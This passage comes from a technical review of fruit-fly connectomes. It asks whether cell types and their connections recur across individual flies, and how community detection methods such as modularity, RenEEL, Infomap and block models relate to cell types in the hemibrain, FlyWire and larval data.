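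The second group, FB1–9, has 897 neurons. Schlegel and colleagues clustered them by shape and connectivity combined, which gave 114 types, compared with 146 in the hemibrain. Of the 114, 44% match one hemibrain type exactly, 11% come from splitting a hemibrain type and 12% from merging several. The remaining 33% recombine neurons from different hemibrain types, which is close to the share of types that the original search did not find.

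FlyWire has 8,453 types, of which 3,643 derive from the hemibrain, 229 were already in other literature and 4,581 are new. The new types mostly come from regions that the hemibrain doesn't cover, so Schlegel and colleagues could compare only the left and right sides of the same fly. This is a weaker test, because they found signs that the two sides share some peculiarities of the individual brain. To estimate how much weaker, they repeated the two-sided procedure on 25 developmental lineages that the hemibrain contains whole, then added the hemibrain. About 70% of the types from the two-sided procedure stayed the same or needed only a simple merge or split, or 84% if cases where a single neuron changed cluster are left out. By that estimate, at least 16% of the new types would need revising when another fly became available.

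### Do the types keep their connections?

Recurring types would be much less useful if they connected to different partners in every fly. To check whether they do, Schlegel and colleagues treated all the synapses from one consensus type onto another as a single edge and compared 572,980 edges that appeared in at least one of the three hemispheres.

FlyWire contained 53% of the edges found in the hemibrain. Only about 60% of the edges on one side of FlyWire appeared on the other side, so changing flies made little difference. Most of the edges that did not reappear are weak. An edge with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given FlyWire hemisphere and a 16% chance of appearing in both. An edge with more than ten synapses had a more than 90% chance of appearing in the other hemispheres. Only 16% of edges are that strong, but they contain about 79% of the synapses.

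Measuring an edge by its share of the target type's input allows for differences in how completely researchers have reconstructed each brain. Edges that supply at least 0.9% of the input also recur more than 90% of the time. The threshold for 99% recurrence is about 31 synapses, or 2.6% of the input. Some edges above that threshold still don't recur. On the right side of FlyWire, a neuron called DNp42 receives 34 synapses from PLP146, but it receives none on the left side or in the hemibrain.

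The strength of an edge is much less predictable than its existence. An edge with 30 synapses in the hemibrain has 29 in FlyWire on average, but a quarter of such edges have fewer than 13 and a twentieth have only one or two. Some of this variation comes from measurement error. Schlegel and colleagues simulated missed synapses, false synapses and incomplete proofreading, and found that these could account for about 65% of the variation between the two sides of FlyWire. They advise against interpreting any difference of 30% or less. The problem may be worse in some circuits. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that differences between reconstructions of the fly's compass circuit are comparable to those between animals.

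These figures may also slightly overstate how consistent the wiring is from fly to fly. They cover only the types that Schlegel and colleagues had matched, partly by their connections, and those types account for 46.5% of the edges in the central brain. Types with less consistent wiring would have been harder to match and so more likely to be left out.

### Kenyon cells: the same types in different numbers

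The number of neurons in a type usually varies little between flies. About a third of the types have different numbers in FlyWire and the hemibrain, but the mean difference is less than one neuron. Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells, are an exception, with 2,597 on the right and 2,580 on the left in FlyWire but 1,917 in the hemibrain.

One type, KCg-m, accounts for most of the surplus and is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire. The cause may be diet, since earlier experiments found that a shortage of protein in larvae increases the number of these cells.

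Despite this, the type's share of the wiring is almost the same in both flies. KCg-m neurons make 32% of all Kenyon cell output synapses and receive 45% of the input synapses. The neurons that bring in smell information send around 55% of their output to KCg-m neurons in every hemisphere. Each KCg-m neuron in FlyWire receives input from between five and six smell channels on average, compared with almost nine in the hemibrain, but the individual connections are about as strong. Each cell receives less inhibition as well as less excitation, so the ratio between them stays similar.

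Schlegel and colleagues also modelled how well the population could tell smells apart. In their model, the best number of channels per cell was lower for the brain with more cells, which fits the observed change. So the fly seems to compensate for extra KCg-m neurons mainly by having each one sample fewer channels.

KCg-m neurons can be compared between the hemibrain and FlyWire without matching them one to one, because the wiring is stable at the level of the type. Under the cutting rule, however, a type should have roughly equal numbers of neurons from each hemisphere, so a strict analyst might reject one with twice as many neurons in one fly as in another. KCg-m is safe because researchers already knew the type from its shape.

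### Three more nervous systems

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, which contain 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. By comparing shapes and connections, the team found a matching type in at least one earlier connectome for 97.5% of the neurons. They revised the types of about 4% of FlyWire's neurons, whereas matching the hemibrain to FlyWire had required revising over 44% of the types.

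Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the definitions are converging. That seems right, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement because one figure counts neurons and the other counts types. More than half of FlyWire's neurons belong to a few hundred optic lobe types, so researchers could revise a large share of the small central brain types while affecting few neurons.

Using a male also makes the recurrence test harder to interpret, because some types should be missing from one sex. Berg and colleagues found 7,205 types with no clear difference in shape between the sexes, 114 that both sexes have in different forms, 262 only in the male and 69 only in the female. The final version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026), reports 8,069, 138, 289 and 71 for the same categories.

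A type found in only one sex might reflect a peculiarity of one fly rather than a sex difference. Berg and colleagues therefore require consistency between the left and right sides. One visual type, with a single neuron in each of FlyWire's optic lobes, seemed absent from the male when only his right lobe was available, but was later found in his left. They estimate that such developmental errors affect fewer than 1% of neurons in each hemisphere. If errors on the two sides are independent, only about three pairs of neurons in the central brain should be missing from both sides, far too few to explain more than a thousand male-specific neurons.

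Gene expression provides further support. Berg and colleagues compared the connectome with microscope images of neurons that express *fruitless* or *doublesex*, two genes that control sexual development. They matched 89% of the male-specific neurons in the central brain to these images, but only 6.4% of the neurons that look the same in both sexes.

Differences in wiring were harder to establish. A statistical test flagged 11% of the edges between types that look the same in both sexes. Berg and colleagues reviewed the 500 types that appeared most often in the flagged edges and changed the classification of fewer than five. Most of the apparent differences came from reconstruction errors or inconsistent type definitions. Berg and colleagues therefore recommend comparing connectomes type by type, and doubt that comparing two graphs neuron by neuron will reveal biological differences.

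The second new connectome covers the brain and nerve cord of a female. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues linked 147,846 neurons to types from earlier work, including 93.1% of those in the central brain and nerve cord. This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because they mostly aimed to give neurons existing labels, some through automatic matching, and did not retype the fly from scratch to see whether the same groups emerged. They attribute the remaining failures to match to differences in shape between datasets, which may come from genes, chance events in development or poor reconstruction.

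Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment*, tested connectivity more strictly by matching the same female's nerve cord to a male's without using shape. Their program searches for the pairing of neurons that makes the two wiring diagrams overlap as much as possible, alternating between gradual adjustments to the whole pairing and swaps of individual neurons. A one-to-one pairing can't be right everywhere, because even two males have different numbers of neurons in 34% of their shared types. The team therefore used the pairing only to measure how similar any two neurons' connections are, and gave each female neuron the type of the male neuron with the most similar connections.

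In 2,899 cases where shape and connectivity disagreed, an expert compared the connectivity match with the best of the top five shape matches from NBLAST, and preferred the connectivity match about 75% of the time. The expert was one of the co-authors, so an independent review would be useful. Still, the result suggests that connections can be a good guide to which neurons correspond in two flies, even though they were a poor guide for drawing new boundaries inside one fly (the 14% from the hemibrain).

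To find sex differences, Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues measured how closely each neuron resembled its twin on the other side of the same nerve cord and its best match in the other sex. A neuron that resembles its twin much more closely probably belongs to a type that differs between the sexes. Among neurons that lie entirely within the cord, they identified 205 male-specific types, 190 female-specific types and 144 types that occur in both sexes but connect differently. More than 2,300 types showed no such difference.

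As a check, they aligned two male cords and found far fewer differences. But the same team had reconstructed both males with the same techniques, while the female came from another project. Berg and colleagues note that technical errors often affect both sides of a brain alike, which could make a type look consistent within the female and different from the male. A second female cord would show how many of the 190 female-specific types are due to sex.

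### Communities have not had the same test

Nobody appears to have divided two fly brains into communities independently and checked whether the two sets match. Grindrod and colleagues compared the left and right sides of the FlyWire brain, but both come from the same fly. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, treats clusters in fly wiring diagrams as hypotheses for experiments to test.

A proper test would need a way to match communities between flies. The most direct way would be to compare the cell types each community contains, which would require matching the types first. Comparing the communities' locations in the brain would avoid this, but many different sets of neurons can occupy the same region.

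The closest evidence concerns a single set of neurons. Kopel (2026), in *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis*, modelled a walker that moves from each neuron to one of its targets, with a probability proportional to the number of synapses between them. A set of neurons that the walker seldom leaves is similar to a community. In both FlyWire and the male brain, the most isolated set of any substantial size consisted of neurons from the central complex, the fly's navigation centre, and the visual pathway leading to it. The set had 891 neurons in FlyWire and about 1,500 in the male brain, counting only connections of at least five synapses, and the walker had a 7 to 11% chance of leaving it at each step.

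The sets overlap in their main types but are not identical. Kopel found them in an exploratory analysis after the planned tests. The search is also sensitive to the threshold for including connections. When Kopel included weak connections in FlyWire, the most isolated set was seven neurons at the edge of the reconstruction, where many partners are missing.

In *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026), Kopel then tested a smaller set, centred on the ellipsoid body, in the female brain-and-cord connectome. Kopel fixed the criteria before looking at that fly's connections. One was that the walker should stay in the set more than 1.3 times as long as it takes to forget where in the set it started. The ratio was 1.40 with all connections included but only 0.84 with the five-synapse threshold, possibly because the software had missed many synapses in that region. Kopel identified the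 set in the new fly by cell-type name, so the test shows that the same types are still fairly isolated as a group, but not that community detection would have found them.

Both analyses also suggest that types explain the result. In the male, Kopel shuffled the targets of individual connections but kept the number of connections from each type to every other type. The shuffled networks contained an isolated set of 714 to 716 neurons, and the real one contained 727. The set therefore does not depend on a special arrangement of individual neurons, and Kopel concludes that the wiring between types recurs from fly to fly.

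## What does community detection find in the fly brain?

Within a single brain, community detection finds groups that often match known anatomy, but the number of groups depends on a setting the analyst chooses. Kunin and colleagues searched the hemibrain at seven settings and found from eight to 4,421 communities.

The search for communities ignored the direction of synapses. This made it more inclusive, because two neurons could be grouped together whichever of them sends the signals. Direction was examined only afterwards, within the communities.

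### Why classical modularity merges small groups

Classical modularity, the measure applied to the toy circuit, is bad at finding small communities in large networks. Suppose that groups *A* and *B* have *m_AB* synapses between them. Merging the two groups raises modularity whenever

$$m_{AB} > \frac{K_A K_B}{2m}$$

The right-hand side is the number of synapses expected between the groups by chance. It shrinks as the total number of synapses *m* grows, even if *A* and *B* stay the same. The hemibrain graph has about 10 million synapses, and an average neuron is part of about 920 of them. Two groups of four average neurons would therefore have about 0.7 synapses between them by chance, so a single synapse, possibly a false one, is enough to make merging them worthwhile.

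Network scientists call this the resolution limit. Guo, Singh and Bassler (2020), in *Resolution limit revisited*, proposed a remedy called generalised modularity density, which multiplies each group's contribution by a power of its density:

$$Q_g = \sum_C \left[\frac{m_C}{m} - \left(\frac{K_C}{2m}\right)^2\right]\rho_C^{\,\chi}, \qquad \rho_C = \frac{2m_C}{n_C(n_C-1)}$$

The bracketed term is the same as in classical modularity. Group *C* has *n_C* neurons, and its density *ρ_C* is the average number of synapses per pair of members. The exponent *χ* sets the resolution. At *χ* = 0, the extra factor is 1 and the formula gives classical modularity. Raising *χ* increases the penalty for merging groups that have few synapses between them, because the merged group is less dense.

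Each column of the toy circuit has 20 synapses among three neurons, a density of about 6.7. Two columns merged have 40 synapses among six neurons, a density of about 2.7. At *χ* = 0, grouping by column scores 0.75 and grouping by pairs of columns scores 0.5. At *χ* = 1 the gap is much larger, with scores of 5 and 1.3. But once the exponent *χ* exceeds about 1.8, detaching every C neuron scores higher than keeping the columns whole, because the A and B neurons of a column alone have a density of 10.

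### How RenEEL searches for the best partition

No known algorithm can quickly find the partition with the highest score in a graph of this size. Fast approximate programs make random choices along the way and give a different answer each time. Kunin and colleagues used a method called RenEEL, which combines many such answers. Guo, Singh and Bassler (2019), in *Reduced network extremal ensemble learning (RenEEL) scheme for community detection*, describe the steps:

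1. Run a fast program many times (typically 100 for the hemibrain) and keep all the partitions.
2. Find each set of neurons that every partition puts in the same group, and merge the set into a single node.
3. Partition this smaller graph several times and take the best result.
4. If the result is new and scores higher than the worst partition in the collection, replace the worst one with it. Otherwise, delete the worst one.
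5. Return to step 2 until only one partition is left.

The program therefore works only on the parts of the network where the partitions disagree. In a test on an email network with 1,133 members, the first round of merging left 446 nodes, and about 300 more rounds reduced these to 10.

The final partition is a consensus only in the sense that it was the last one left in a single run. It may not be the best one possible. RenEEL never separates neurons that it has merged, so it can't correct a mistake shared by all the partitions in the collection. Still, on standard test networks, RenEEL found the highest modularity values known at the time.

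### Eight communities in the hemibrain

Kunin and colleagues first tried the method on a fly larva's mushroom body, the neuropil that contains the Kenyon cells, which has 365 neurons in their data. At *χ* = 0, the search separated the left half, the right half, and a bundle of 34 neurons that serve both halves. It also found two very small groups. Most corresponding neurons on the two sides fell into different communities, even though they would belong to the same cell type.

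In the adult hemibrain, setting *χ* = 0 gave eight communities. One corresponds to the mushroom body and another to the fan-shaped body. The fan-shaped body community has 2,391 neurons, 97% of which have synapses in that region, and it includes 90% of all the hemibrain neurons that do. A third community contains the ellipsoid body and the pathway that brings it visual information about polarised light.

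Two large communities split most of the remaining optic lobe tissue and the lower neuropils. The smallest community has only 88 neurons because it comes from a part of the optic lobe that the hemibrain dataset only partly covers.

The other two communities divide the superior neuropils, a poorly understood region at the top of the brain. The outer part of this region joins the antennal lobe and the lateral horn in a community that carries smell information. The inner parts, from both hemispheres, form a community that links the fan-shaped body to the mushroom body. Kunin and colleagues present this division as a new way to organise the region. The boundary follows a border anatomists had already drawn between named neuropils, so the new claim is mainly about which distant regions each part is grouped with.

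Physical proximity alone does not explain the communities. The visual pathways stretch across nearly the whole width of the hemibrain, while the mushroom body and the two communities in the superior neuropils are detected as separate even though they lie close together.

In a much coarser map based on an older database, *Optimized connectome architecture for sensory-motor integration* reports five communities: smell, hearing/touch, movement, left vision, and right vision. The map's nodes were brain regions, so the analysis could not place neurons from the same region in different communities.

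### What finer settings add

| Exponent *χ* | Communities | Average size, leaving out single neurons | Average density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2,717 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 700 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 175 | 277 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 440 | 67 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 1,485 | 16 | 23.5 |
| 0.75 | 3,076 | 7.5 | 27.6 |
| 1 | 4,421 | 5.1 | 30.4 |

The average sizes imply that the community counts include many single neurons, which make up 37 of the 68 communities at 0.05 and 97 of the 175 at 0.1.

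Kunin and colleagues searched for communities separately at each setting, and the method does not force small communities to fit inside large ones. Even so, on average, at least 85% of a finer community lies within one of the original eight. The largest community at the 0.05 setting, for example, has 87% of its 4,345 neurons in one of the eight and 11% in another.

The communities match anatomy most clearly in the fan-shaped body. Anatomists divide this region into layers stacked from bottom to top, nine in the hemibrain. At *χ* = 0.1 it splits into four communities, which correspond roughly to layer 1, layer 2, layers 3 to 6 and layers 7 to 9. At *χ* = 0.5 the communities separate all the layers except 4 from 5 and 7 from 8. The lower layers are involved in navigation and the upper ones in arousal, so the division probably has some functional meaning.

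The search recovered the layers without any information about where neurons are, which is impressive. At the finer settings, however, most layers contain several communities, each lying mainly within one or two layers. Someone who saw only the list of communities would not know which ones to combine into a layer.

At the finest settings, some communities are small circuits that repeat side by side, like the columns of the toy circuit. The fan-shaped body has 18 neurons of type PFGs and 31 of type hDK, which all belong to one community at *χ* = 0.5. At *χ* = 1.0, this community breaks into small groups, each with one or two PFGs neurons and up to three hDK neurons per PFGs neuron. The groups tile the middle layers, and neurons of the same type have few connections with each other. Other researchers had already described this circuit and suggested that it helps regulate sleep.

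The pathway into the ellipsoid body has a similar pattern. At *χ* = 0.75, about three quarters of the 346 neurons of the visual type MC61 fall into small communities, and the members of each community typically signal to the same one or two neurons of another type.

Kunin and colleagues used cell types to find these circuits among the thousands of small communities and to argue that the circuits are real. A single community of three neurons could easily be noise, but a pattern that repeats many times with the same types is unlikely to be.

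### Robustness checks

Because RenEEL makes random choices, Kunin and colleagues ran it 100 times with different random seeds and counted how often each pair of neurons ended up in the same community. Pairs that were always or never together were orders of magnitude more common than pairs that were sometimes together.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any partition with many groups separates most pairs. If the hemibrain had 440 communities of equal size, 99.8% of pairs would be in different communities, and even two unrelated partitions would agree on nearly every pair. A more informative figure would be the share of pairs that stay together in all 100 runs, out of those that are together in at least one.

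The second check removed synapses that the detection software had marked as low-confidence. The large communities barely changed, but at finer settings the search found more communities, because removing synapses had weakened or cut some of the connections holding groups together. Missing synapses can therefore create small communities that don't exist in the fly, and the software misses about a fifth of real synapses on average.

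Neither check tests for errors that affect some kinds of neuron or some regions more than others, and Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could change the finer communities. The checks also don't correct for neurons cut off at the edge of the hemibrain. Because every run used the same measure, the checks can't show whether a different method would find the same boundaries. *Functions of C. elegans Neurons from Synaptic Connectivity*, a study of the worm, warns that boundaries vary with the algorithm and with an "unavoidable arbitrary threshold parameter".

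### Why no resolution is the right one

Guo and colleagues argue that there should be no single best value of *χ*. They built an artificial network of 625 nodes with groups nested inside groups. Their method found the 5 largest groups when *χ* was below 2.8, 25 groups when it was between 2.9 and 6.4, and 125 groups when it was above 6.5, and all three divisions describe the network correctly.

The artificial network has clear levels, since the number of groups stays the same over long ranges of *χ*. No level stands out in the hemibrain, where the number of communities rises at every step in the table, though seven settings may be too few to reveal a plateau.

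Guo and colleagues suggest choosing the value of *χ* that best reproduces groups already known from the same network or a similar one. That makes sense for extending existing anatomy to new regions, but agreement with the known anatomy is then no longer independent evidence for the communities. Where no such groups are known, they suggest *χ* = 1 as a default. In the hemibrain, this gives groups of about five neurons, which hardly simplifies the graph.

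A single setting may not suit every part of the same brain either. *On community structure in complex networks (2019)* explains, for a related measure, that a value fine enough to separate the groups in one part of a network can break up genuine groups in another. The hemibrain seems to have this problem. Kenyon cells have many but weak connections with each other, so they split into smaller communities as *χ* rises. Many of the neurons that form a ring in the ellipsoid body connect strongly with their own type and stay together even at the finest settings.

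Schlegel and colleagues could compare hemispheres to decide how finely to divide neurons into cell types. In principle, analysts could choose the resolution of communities similarly, by raising *χ* until the communities in two brains stop matching. The hemibrain alone doesn't allow even a left-right comparison, because it covers mostly one side.

### Communities in the whole brain

FlyWire covers both sides of the brain. In *Fluctuation-dissipation of the Kuramoto model on fruit-fly connectomes*, Ódor, Papp and Deco (2025) searched an earlier version of FlyWire for communities with Louvain, a fast program that maximises classical modularity. The best partition had a modularity of about 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the hemibrain. Because modularity subtracts the share of connections expected by chance, at least 65% of FlyWire's connections lie within communities. Both modularity values are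 well above the noteworthy level of 0.3, but below the 0.91 to 0.92 that the paper reports for human connectomes, which come from brain scans and don't show individual neurons.

Grindrod and colleagues analysed FlyWire's central brain with a different method, Infomap. They kept the direction of connections but not their strength, counting every connection of at least five synapses equally. Infomap models a walker like the one in Kopel's analysis and searches for the partition that gives the shortest description of the walker's route. Different communities can reuse the same short labels for their neurons, much as different towns can have streets with the same name. The description is short if the walker seldom moves between communities, since each move requires naming the new one.

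Infomap divided 32,272 neurons into 67 communities of very different sizes. Infomap's random walker spends 94% of its time in 21 of them, which contain 90% of the neurons. Many extend across large parts of the brain. Grindrod and colleagues compared the 21 communities with 21 groups based only on position and found an agreement score of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical partitions.

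The 21 communities are also nearly symmetrical. Fifteen are close to their own mirror images, and the other six form three left-right pairs. The members of each pair connect to the rest of the brain in nearly the same pattern. The pairs are better evidence that the communities are real, because the search found a similar group on each side without information about which neurons correspond. It found each community that spans both sides only once, so the symmetry of those communities shows only that they include similar regions on the left and right.

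Signals also tend to flow in one direction between these communities, from those that mostly send to those that mostly receive. Grindrod and colleagues found that this ordering was stronger than in networks with randomised connection directions. The search of the hemibrain could not have revealed the ordering because it ignored the direction of connections.

### The rich club

All of these methods put every neuron in exactly one community, which is a poor fit for neurons with partners all over the brain. Lin and colleagues found that FlyWire has a large "rich club", a set of well-connected neurons that connect to each other more than expected. It contains 40,218 neurons, about 30% of those in the brain. Two of its members are 5.4 times as likely to be connected as two neurons chosen at random.

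That ratio overstates how special the club is. Its members have more than 37 connections each, counting inputs and outputs, but the mean across the graph is about 41, raised by a few neurons with very many connections. Neurons with many connections would also often connect to each other by chance. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the connections while keeping each neuron's number of connections, the real club was only a few percent denser than the shuffled one. When they also kept the connection rates within and between neuropils, the extra density disappeared. So the rich club seems to result largely from which neuropils its members connect.

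Even so, these neurons keep the brain connected. About 18% of the club's members receive input in both hemispheres, compared with 11% of neurons overall. Lin and colleagues removed neurons in order, starting with the best connected. Most of the remaining neurons could still reach one another until the removals reached neurons with about 50 connections. The network then split into the left and right hemispheres, and neither half broke up until about 60% of all neurons were gone. The network never split into pieces like the eight hemibrain communities.

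This is compatible with the communities, because two dense groups belong to the same piece if even one path runs between them in each direction. It does mean that communities are denser regions of one continuous network and that their boundaries cut through many working connections. A partition has to assign a neuron with partners in three communities to one of them and treat its other connections as links between groups.

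In *C. elegans* the rich club has 11 neurons, or 4% of the total, so an analyst could set them aside and divide the rest into communities. In the fly, that would leave out almost a third of the brain. The fly's rich club also includes 676 "broadcasters", with at least five times as many outputs as inputs, and 638 "integrators", with the reverse. Community detection can't distinguish these two groups by that difference if it ignores the direction of connections.

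## How do communities and cell types overlap, and which describes the wiring better?

Large communities in the hemibrain mostly contain whole cell types, while small ones often contain only a few neurons of each type. Cell types show which kinds of neuron connect, and communities help show which individual neurons do, so neither grouping fully describes the wiring where a type has many members. Researchers have measured the overlap in some detail but know much less about how well the two groupings describe the wiring when combined.

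### Two measures of overlap

Kunin and colleagues found their communities from the density of connections alone. They then compared them with the types that Scheffer and colleagues had given to more than 90% of the hemibrain's neurons. One of their measures, heterogeneity, is the entropy of the types in a community:

$$\text{Het}(C) = -\sum_T \frac{n_{CT}}{n_C}\,\log_2\frac{n_{CT}}{n_C}$$

Community *C* has *n_C* neurons, of which *n_CT* belong to type *T*. The result, in bits, is 0 if all the neurons are of one type and log₂ *n* if *n* types are equally common.

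The other measure, completeness, is the share of each type that the community captures, averaged over the community's neurons:

$$\text{Com}(C) = \sum_T \frac{n_{CT}}{n_C}\cdot\frac{n_{CT}}{n_T}$$

Here *n_T* is the number of neurons of type *T* in the whole graph. A community has a completeness of 1 if it contains every neuron of every type found in it.

One community from the fan-shaped body has 63 neurons: 31 hΔK (also written hDK), 18 PFGs, 6 FB6A, 4 FB6M, 2 FB6D and 2 ExR3. Its heterogeneity is about 1.91 bits, a little less than that of an even mixture of four types. The community contains every neuron of these six types in the hemibrain, so its completeness is 1.

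Its fragments at the finest setting score very differently. For example, a fragment with two PFGs and four hΔK neurons would have a heterogeneity of 0.92 bits. Its completeness would be only 0.12, because it contains a ninth of the PFGs and about an eighth of the hΔK neurons.

### How closely communities follow types

| Communities | Mean completeness |
|---|---|
| The eight at the coarsest setting | 0.8 |
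| All communities at finer settings | 0.4 |
| Those with at least 10 neurons, finer settings | 0.5–0.7 |
| Those with at least 100 neurons, finer settings | 0.8–0.9 |

High completeness is partly automatic for large communities, since a community containing the whole brain would have a completeness of 1. Small communities also have some automatic completeness, because many hemibrain types consist of a single neuron and are complete in whichever community contains it. If every neuron were its own community, the mean completeness would equal the number of types divided by the number of neurons, or roughly a quarter. Against that baseline, the average of 0.4 is modest, but 0.8 to 0.9 for communities of a hundred or more neurons is impressive, since even 100 neurons are less than half a percent of the graph.

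Kunin and colleagues shuffled the type labels among the neurons 100 times to get a baseline for heterogeneity. The larger communities had significantly lower entropy than communities of the same size with shuffled labels. At the finer settings, the largest communities had only a few bits of entropy, so they consist mostly of a few common types. Communities that combined high heterogeneity with low completeness appeared only in the shuffled data.

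This baseline is weak because neurons of the same type tend to lie in the same part of the brain, and shuffling the labels scatters each type across the brain. Any spatially compact group of neurons, even one chosen without using connection data, would probably contain fewer types than the shuffled groups. The comparison therefore shows that communities match types better than chance, but not that they match them better than groups based on location would.

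Development may also contribute to the overlap between communities and cell types. At coarse settings, most neurons whose fibres run in the same bundle from the cell bodies fall into one community. Scheffer and colleagues had sorted neurons into types mostly within these bundles, so a community that keeps a bundle together also keeps its types together.

### A type as a community, several types as a community, and a type in pieces

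Some cell types form their own communities, including many of the ring neuron types in the ellipsoid body. At the finest setting, the search returns communities of only one or two ring types, with low heterogeneity and high completeness.

Other communities contain several whole types. The 63-neuron community is one example, and at coarser settings nearly the entire central complex forms a few such communities. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a community with high heterogeneity and high completeness may be a functional circuit. Its member types can differ greatly in shape and partners, so cell typing alone would not group them. A list of 63 neuron numbers would not reveal much without the type labels, which show that the community contains six complete types and is therefore worth investigating.

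The remaining pattern is a type divided among many small communities, each containing a copy of the same circuit. To find such types, Kunin and colleagues followed each type as they raised the resolution. They calculated how far its neurons stayed together:

$$\text{FT}(T) = \sum_C \left(\frac{n_{CT}}{n_T}\right)^2$$

This is 1 if one community contains the whole type, and 0.1 if ten communities share it equally. They also calculated what share of those communities the type made up. If a type splits between communities while that share stays the same, its neurons are probably in communities with similar contents.

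This is how they found the repeated circuits of hΔK and PFGs neurons. PFGs neurons carry signals into the fan-shaped body from the protocerebral bridge, another neuropil of the central complex. Each PFGs neuron branches in one column of the fan-shaped body, while each hΔK neuron links two columns on opposite sides of it.

One copy of the circuit shares its community with both ExR3 neurons and two of the FB6A neurons. These four neurons have strong connections in both directions with all the hΔK and PFGs neurons, including those in the other communities. A partition puts each neuron in only one community, so the list of communities makes it look as if one copy of the circuit has four extra neurons. Grouping the neurons by type shows that the same four connect to every copy.

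The visual type MC61 forms a similar pattern. MC61 neurons carry signals from the optic lobe to a small region called the anterior optic tubercle, where TuBu neurons relay them to the ring neurons. Each small community of MC61 neurons typically includes the one or two TuBu neurons they signal to, and the communities tile the tubercle. This arrangement probably preserves the layout of the visual field, but Kunin and colleagues could not check this because the hemibrain leaves out the part of the optic lobe where MC61 neurons collect their input.

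Type labels alone would have shown that MC61 connects to TuBu, but not that each TuBu neuron has its own patch of MC61 neurons. The communities show the patches, but we need the labels to recognise them as copies of one circuit.

### Block models can find either kind of group

Modularity rewards only dense groups. A stochastic block model is more flexible, because it allows any probability of connection from one group to another. For neurons *i* and *j* in groups *g_i* and *g_j*, this is

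$$P(i \to j) = B_{g_i g_j}$$

If the largest entries of the table *B* are on its diagonal, the groups are communities. If they are off the diagonal, neurons in a group connect mainly to another group, as neurons of the same cell type often do. In the toy circuit, grouping by type gives a probability of 1/4 for a connection from an A neuron to a B neuron, 1/4 from B to C, and 0 for every other pair of types. Grouping by column gives a probability of 1/3 within each column and 0 between columns. Both tables are valid block models of the same circuit.

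Betzel, Puxeddu and Seguin (2024), in *Hierarchical communities in the larval Drosophila connectome*, fitted a hierarchical block model to the 2,952 neurons of a fly larva's brain. The model's seven levels contain 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 36 and 77 groups. The researchers sampled 10,000 good partitions, which were variations on a single solution, and analysed the consensus.

They then compared the density of connections inside each pair of groups with the density between them. In 94% of pairs, connections were denser inside both groups than between them. In 4%, one group was a dense core and the other a sparse periphery. In the remaining 2%, neurons connected more to the other group than to their own. Interneurons, which link other neurons within the brain, were overrepresented in the last two kinds of pair.

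The 94% is a share of pairs of groups, not the share of groups that are communities. In a sparse network, most pairs of groups share few connections, and such a pair counts as internally dense even if both groups are only slightly dense. Still, the model could have found groups like the toy circuit's types, and it mostly found dense ones. A hierarchical version of modularity also gave similar partitions, so the choice of method seems to matter less at this scale than one might expect.

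The groups also matched known kinds of neuron. At the level with ten groups, for example, one consisted largely of neurons involved in sensing the body's position, and another contained many Kenyon cells. Betzel and colleagues tested these matches against shuffled labels that kept the tendency of nearby neurons to have similar labels. Many matches passed this test, which is stricter than the one Kunin and colleagues used. But the labels were broad categories such as "Kenyon cell", so the test doesn't show that the groups separate types as fine as those in the adult brain.

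The fitted model also generated 100 artificial networks. In the real brain, the shortest path between two neurons usually starts inside one group, crosses between groups, and ends inside another. The artificial networks had the same pattern, so the groups and each neuron's approximate number of connections are enough to reproduce this feature of the wiring.

### The larval mushroom body, grouped both ways

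The clearest direct contrast comes from the larva's mushroom body. *Semiparametric spectral modeling of the Drosophila connectome* (Priebe, Park and colleagues, 2017) used spectral embedding, which turns each neuron's connections into a few coordinates, and then grouped the resulting points with ordinary clustering. Neurons that connect to the same partners in the same way get nearly the same coordinates, even if they don't connect to each other.

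*Statistical inference on random dot product graphs* (Athreya, Fishkind and colleagues, 2017) clusters the 213 connected neurons in the right half of the mushroom body, which belong to four broad types. It represents each neuron by six coordinates, three for outputs and three for inputs. Six clusters scored best on a standard criterion that penalises extra clusters.

| Neuron type | Neurons | How the clusters divided them |
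|---|---|---|
| Projection neurons | 63 | 61 in one cluster |
| Output neurons | 29 | 28 in one cluster |
| Input neurons | 21 | 19 in one cluster |
| Kenyon cells | 100 | 57, 25, 16 and 2 across four clusters |

Most spectral clusters consist almost entirely of one cell type, but the communities that Kunin and colleagues found in the two halves of the mushroom body mix types. At finer settings, each half split into one community with the input and output neurons and another with the projection neurons. The Kenyon cells were divided between the two, each placed where its connections were strongest. In each half, the Kenyon cells, input neurons and output neurons form a tightly connected circuit, which spectral clustering separates. Kunin and colleagues regard the two kinds of method as complementary.

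The Kenyon cells also show a weakness of the block model, which treats all members of a group as interchangeable. When Athreya and colleagues plotted the coordinates, the Kenyon cells formed an arc from oldest to youngest. A block model has to cut this arc into arbitrary pieces, so one cluster contains mostly old cells and another only the youngest. With four clusters, the true number of types, the result was worse, because most of the input and output neurons joined the largest Kenyon cell cluster. *Latent structure blockmodels for Bayesian spectral graph clustering* (2021) describes a model in which the members of a type can lie along a curve, and reports that with four groups this model recovers the types much better than ordinary spectral clustering.

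### Counting bits in the toy circuit

One way to compare two partitions is to ask how much information about the wiring is still missing once the partition is known. The toy circuit has 12 neurons, so there are 12 × 11 = 132 possible directed connections, of which eight exist. The synapse counts can be ignored because they are all 10. For each pair of groups *r* and *s*, let *N_rs* be the number of possible connections from *r* to *s*, and *e_rs* the number that exist. An efficient code that knows these rates needs about

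$$\text{bits} = \sum_{r,s} N_{rs}\,H\!\left(\frac{e_{rs}}{N_{rs}}\right), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With no partition, this is 132 × *H*(8/132), or 43.5 bits.

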